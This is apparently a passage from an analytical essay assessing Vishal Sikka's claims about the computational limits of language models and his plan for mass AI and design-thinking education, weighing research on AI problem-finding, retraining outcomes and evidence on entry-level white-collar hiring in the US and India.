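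The argument is sound for a single step of a single model, but the paper's claim is broader. A model repeats the calculation for every token it writes, so a longer answer gives it more computation. Reasoning models use this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't believe such models escape the limit, partly because the number of reasoning tokens is too small for many complex tasks. The number of tokens is a practical limit that developers can raise.

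One of the paper's own examples also fails. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers by the ordinary method takes about n³ steps, which the paper treats as beyond a model's reach for large n. But the two tables contain 2n² numbers, so a prompt that includes them has at least 2n² tokens, and N² is at least 4n⁴, which is always more than n³. The model therefore has enough operations for the multiplication, though it may well get it wrong for other reasons.

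A model can also write an ordinary program and have a computer run it, much as a person uses a calculator. The paper accounts for this to some extent, since it is about individual models and acknowledges that several working together can do more. It still gives users good reason not to trust one model's quick answer to a long exact calculation, and not to treat a second model's approval as proof that the answer is correct.

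This advice would make a good lesson because it joins the two things Sikka wants people to learn, AI and how to frame problems. A dispatcher who asks an AI for the shortest delivery route may have no practical way to check the answer. If the vans only need a route under 500 kilometres, the dispatcher can ask for that and check it by adding up the distances. The dispatcher needs to know something about both subjects to see that the second question is better.

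### Who would teach them?

Sikka has not set out such a lesson or a curriculum that would include it. He also has not said who would teach a billion people, what it would cost, or how to tell whether it had worked. In 2018 he praised China for setting clear goals for AI, including how many people it wanted in the field. His own proposals to India specify a number of people but include no test of what they should be able to do.

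The AI class at Infosys lasted about three weeks. If a billion people took a similar class in groups of 40, and each teacher ran 15 classes a year, teaching them all would take roughly 170,000 teachers ten years. That is more than half the number of machine-learning engineers Sikka counted worldwide. Online teaching would need far fewer teachers, which may be why digital classrooms appeal to him.

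India has since begun something similar on a smaller scale. Its free introductory course, YUVA AI for ALL, had 8.5 million enrolments by July 2026, according to QS's *India's AI skills ambition*. That is less than 1 percent of a billion, and many people who enrol may never finish. In FutureSkills PRIME, a government and industry programme for people already in work, 1.3 million of the 3.4 million who registered have completed their training.

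Sikka also has a financial stake in AI. He has founded two companies that sell AI to businesses, and Business Today describes him as an early investor in OpenAI. Both his enthusiasm for AI and his warnings about it suit his business. In Delhi he said that companies need correct, verifiable systems, and that Vianai's software, which sits on top of language models, provides them. The 2025 paper lists Vianai among the efforts to overcome the limits it describes. Readers can check the paper's mathematics, but they have only Sikka's word for the 14-day rebuild and the distributor's decision.

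## Can education and problem finding keep people employed as AI improves?

Sikka predicted that machines would take over any problem that someone could state precisely. Recent progress in mathematics supports his prediction, as AI systems solved several long-standing open problems in 2026. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, contrasted this with biology and chemistry, where AI has made much less difference. Open conjectures suit machines well because their statements are unambiguous and mathematicians can check proposed proofs against formal rules.

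Sikka's case for education assumes that people will remain better than machines at finding problems, and that teaching will reach them while employers still want to hire them.

### Who finds better problems?

Some experiments on AI and creativity give both the people and the AI a problem to solve, so they test problem solving, which Sikka already expected machines to do well. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (Luan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 pairs of people with pairs of AI agents running on GPT-4. Each pair had to suggest ways to improve the food in a staff cafeteria, deal with disruptive employee parties, and save water. In one arrangement, one agent proposed an idea and the other criticised it until it earned full marks, which took about four rounds. Trained judges rated the AI pairs' ideas as more creative and more novel than the human pairs' on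 all three tasks.

In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), by contrast, raters gave human product ideas a higher average novelty score than GPT-4's, 40.6 percent against 36.7 percent. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither result is strong evidence about current models. The cafeteria task also didn't test problem finding, because no one had to ask whether the food was the real problem.

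Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing problem finding in *IdeaTaste*. They gave AI agents the published research in four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 research proposals. They then compared the proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026. In one version of the test, each agent was assigned only a research area and had to choose everything else.

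The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18 percent as well as the papers matched one another. In automated research, 19.1 percent of the papers shared a problem with another new paper, but only 2.1 percent shared one with a proposal that the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote when it chose its own direction. Its proposals were also less varied, covering 36 kinds of task, compared with 200 in an equal number of papers. Giving each agent a topic raised the number to 125, which suggests that it helps when someone else assigns the topics.

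Zhong and colleagues think AI's main weakness is turning a problem into a workable plan, because the AI proposals shared problems with the human papers far more often than they shared approaches. That would nearly reverse Sikka's division of labour. But human papers also share problems with one another much more often than approaches, because an approach is more specific, so the pattern is weak evidence that machines find problems better than they solve them.

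A proposal that resembles no human paper could still be good, so eleven reviewers scored 96 proposals and 96 of the 2026 papers without knowing which were which.

| Average score out of 100 | 2026 papers | All AI proposals | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 | 63.5 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 | 51.0 |
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 | 75.0 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 | 67.2 |
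| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 | 61.7 |

The human papers scored higher on average, most clearly on whether the idea would work. Proposals with no human counterpart scored lower on expected success than the other proposals, so few of them were good ideas that researchers had overlooked. DeepSeek's model scored higher than the papers on contribution, which comes closest to measuring whether a problem was worth choosing, but that lead is uncertain because the sample included only 16 of its proposals. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so people's real advantage is probably smaller than these averages suggest.

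People may have a firmer advantage in finding out what other people want. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) compared language models' predictions with the results of 29 preference tests that organisations had run on real designs. The models failed to predict which designs people preferred, though the reasons they gave often sounded plausible. Detailed personas and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, even with GPT-5.2. This supports Sikka's insistence on starting from users, since a chocolate company that asks a model whether customers would eat a sugarless bar may get a convincing but wrong answer.

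Scientists already use AI for some of the work of choosing research problems. In the OpenAI study *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academics sent to ChatGPT. The academics often asked it what to investigate when they were exploring a field, but when working on a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

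### Learning to find problems by solving them

Robert Floyd's habit of solving a problem, restating it and solving it again suggests how a machine could learn to find problems. It would propose several versions of a problem, solve each one, and keep the version with the most useful solution. Deciding which version is better is the hard part. In mathematics and programming, some measures are easy to compute, such as the length of a proof or the speed of an algorithm, so a system that is good at solving problems could run much of Floyd's loop by itself. For the chocolate company, the measure depends on what parents and children will buy, which someone has to find out.

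Researchers are now training machines to make such judgements. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system that predicts which of two research ideas will perform better in experiments. In language processing, it was right 64.4 percent of the time and clearly beat human experts. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers trained one model to judge papers using signals such as citations, then used its judgements to train a second model to propose ideas. The second model's ideas were rated higher for potential impact than those of the comparison models.

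Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, took puzzles from recent papers, had 26 models propose hypotheses, and asked the papers' authors to rate them. A total of 6,749 scientists replied. A fairly small model trained on the ratings was right 69 percent of the time when picking which of two biology hypotheses a scientist would find more novel. Existing automatic judges did little better than chance. For comparison, two human reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed on which was better about 61 percent of the time, though that figure comes from different material.

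Sikka would probably reply that situations nobody has modelled keep arising. That reply is stronger for situations so new that nobody has rated anything like them, because a network can learn part of a scientist's taste from ratings, just as it can learn to recognise a cat from labelled pictures. A model trained on citations will also tend to favour what a field already values. Bao and colleagues found that every model they tested was less likely than people to propose that an effect does not exist, though a field sometimes needs that proposal.

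### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Even if people remain better at finding problems, employers may not need many more people to do it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as experiments and data collection. In a laboratory like that, new hypotheses have to wait to be tested, and hiring more people to run experiments would shorten the wait.

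The survey recruited scientists from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that his team did not look at the quality of the waiting hypotheses. About half of the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If the waiting hypotheses are mostly safe ideas, someone who can pick out the few worth testing is valuable, and Sikka wants to teach a similar skill.

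Sikka could also point out that design thinking includes building and testing rough versions. That answer is reasonable for software, where a rough version takes an afternoon, but weaker for laboratory biology, where testing requires equipment and years of practical training.

### What retraining has done for people who lost their jobs

Retraining has had mixed results in the United States, and most of the evidence predates today's AI. *Further Education During Unemployment* (2023) compares unemployed people who enrolled in further education with others who had similar earnings histories but did not enrol. The students earned less while studying, then earned more than the comparison group for a sustained period. Most of the gain came from more of them having jobs rather than from higher pay. This is encouraging for Sikka, who hopes education will protect employment. But people who choose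 to enrol may be more determined than those who don't, and matching on past earnings cannot fully remove that difference.

The same paper cites less encouraging evaluations of federal training under the Workforce Investment Act. The effects on laid-off workers were zero or negative for years. So retraining can work, but government funding for courses doesn't guarantee that it will.

In the McKinsey report *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to change occupation over the next decade, with a range of 6 million to 16 million. They expect the economy to create more jobs than automation replaces, but think that only one in seven of these workers could move into a growing job with little or no retraining. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential or certification, and many are in healthcare and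 construction. An office clerk who wants to become a nurse needs a nursing qualification, which neither a design-thinking course nor an AI class provides.

Sikka would probably say that he wants to teach the ability to learn, which would help with the nursing course too. McKinsey's figures give him some support, because demand for curiosity, resilience and willingness to learn has tripled since 2022. Demand for AI fluency has grown elevenfold.

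Basic AI training does not take long. Saadia Zahidi, a managing director at the World Economic Forum, said on its podcast that about 30 hours of study gives people a basic understanding of AI and big data, and that becoming more proficient takes about 137 hours. The three-week AI class at Infosys would have taken roughly 120 hours if it was full-time. A day of design thinking training is much shorter, and its effect at Infosys is unknown. The preference tests show why a designer should talk to users, but they don't show that a course makes anyone better at it.

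### People who were never hired

A company can retrain only the people it employs, and many of the Americans whom AI may be affecting were never hired. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports findings from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The American economy has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million (4.5 percent) fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the researchers, "the missing workers aren't being laid off"; employers had not hired them in the first place.

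AI is only a possible cause. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. One of their findings points more towards AI. In industries that use it widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. But those industries may also have hired the most during the boom.

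US wage data in *Practice Makes Perfect* (2026) also show a shift, but a smaller one. The paper compares the years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with the period from then until June 2026. The share of workers under 30 fell from 19 to 18 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and rose from 32.9 to 33.3 percent in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations' share of total employment rose slightly, so these figures fit slower hiring of young people better than a general collapse in employment.

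Indian evidence on graduate hiring is mixed. According to Oneindia's *AI To Hit India's IT Fresher Jobs?* (2026), Infosys founder Narayana Murthy told engineering students in December that the mass recruitment of graduates may not return soon. Infosys's headcount has barely grown in the past year, but if about 12.7 percent of its staff leave each year, it has to hire some 40,000 people annually to keep its headcount level. It could fill many of those places with experienced workers rather than graduates.

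Cognizant, an American competitor of Infosys, is hiring more graduates. Its chief executive, Ravi Kumar, told the World Economic Forum that it had hired 12,000 in 2024 and 20,000 in 2025, and would hire even more in 2026. He did not say how many were in India.

Sikka's work at Infosys did little for people outside the company, since new graduates took its design-thinking course after they were hired. His later plan to teach AI to a billion Indians would reach graduates before they are hired. If 100 graduates compete for 50 jobs, teaching all of them changes who gets hired but still leaves 50 without work. The plan raises employment only if better skills lead companies to create more jobs or graduates to start companies.

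Sikka expects cheaper projects to lead to more projects, and entrepreneurship to add to what education does. Infosys kept adding employees for most of the following decade, which supports his view. Its headcount growth has nearly stopped in the past year. That is too short a period to prove him wrong, but it is what one would see if AI had begun to save labour faster than new projects required it.

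### Is education enough?

Kumar's view is closest to Sikka's. In *Learning and work are converging in an integrated new life template* (2026), he argues that people can no longer study, work and retire in that order, and will have to return to learning several times. He wants paid apprenticeships, and schools that rely less on memorising. He also lists problem finding, checking AI's work and taking responsibility for the outcome among the jobs of the future. He expects companies to have more junior staff than before, because AI lets beginners do useful work sooner.

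Besides education, Kumar supports a temporary tax on "digital labour" that eliminates tasks instead of helping people do more. He proposed it to the World Economic Forum, saying that old jobs are disappearing faster than new ones are arriving. Sikka's remark that whoever owns the software captures the value of the labour it replaces is a good argument for such a tax, though he made it to explain why Infosys needed its own software.

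Unlike Kumar, India's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, expects junior ranks to shrink. "The bottom rungs of the ladder are being sawn off," he told a management conference in September, as reported in IANS's *AI could pose major challenge to management education by replacing entry-level work* (2026). He worries that AI now does the routine work through which people learn judgement. He said one AI elective would not be enough, and wants management schools to teach judgement through cases and decision-making exercises. He admitted that the things AI can't do tend to be the hardest to teach in a classroom.

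Sikka would agree with much of this. He too thinks people become wise by doing things, and Zero Distance had teams look for problems in their own projects. That answers Nageswaran's point about electives but not his point about the ladder. The Infosys team with the data warehouse could practise only because it had one to run. Schools would have to give real projects to students whom no company has hired yet.

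Others doubt that any teaching can keep up with AI. At the India AI Impact Summit, Aparna Ganesh of the Tata group's parent company said that by the end of one round of upskilling "the landscape has already shifted", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *India AI Summit Flags Urgent Reset in Skills Model*. Bhaskar Chakravorti, who works on the digital economy at Tufts University, argues similarly in Digital Planet's *Upskilling for workers cannot keep up with the speed of AI-driven disruption*. He wants governments and businesses to rethink social safety nets and public policy as well as training.

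Sikka's best reply is to teach principles that outlast any particular tool, starting in school. That may well work for an eight-year-old. But a 45-year-old programmer who loses a job this year needs an income while learning, and in the American study of further education, students' earnings fell before they rose. Without savings or public support, some people who would benefit from retraining cannot afford to start, so Chakravorti's safety net would make Sikka's plan more likely to succeed.

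Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, would prioritize jobs over cash payments. Irwin and Brown reported that he wants to spend part of the revenue from AI's productivity gains on creating work in caregiving, education and public services. Employers also have more reason to train people when workers are scarce. Sikka's own plan would create some of these jobs, because teaching a billion people would require many teachers.
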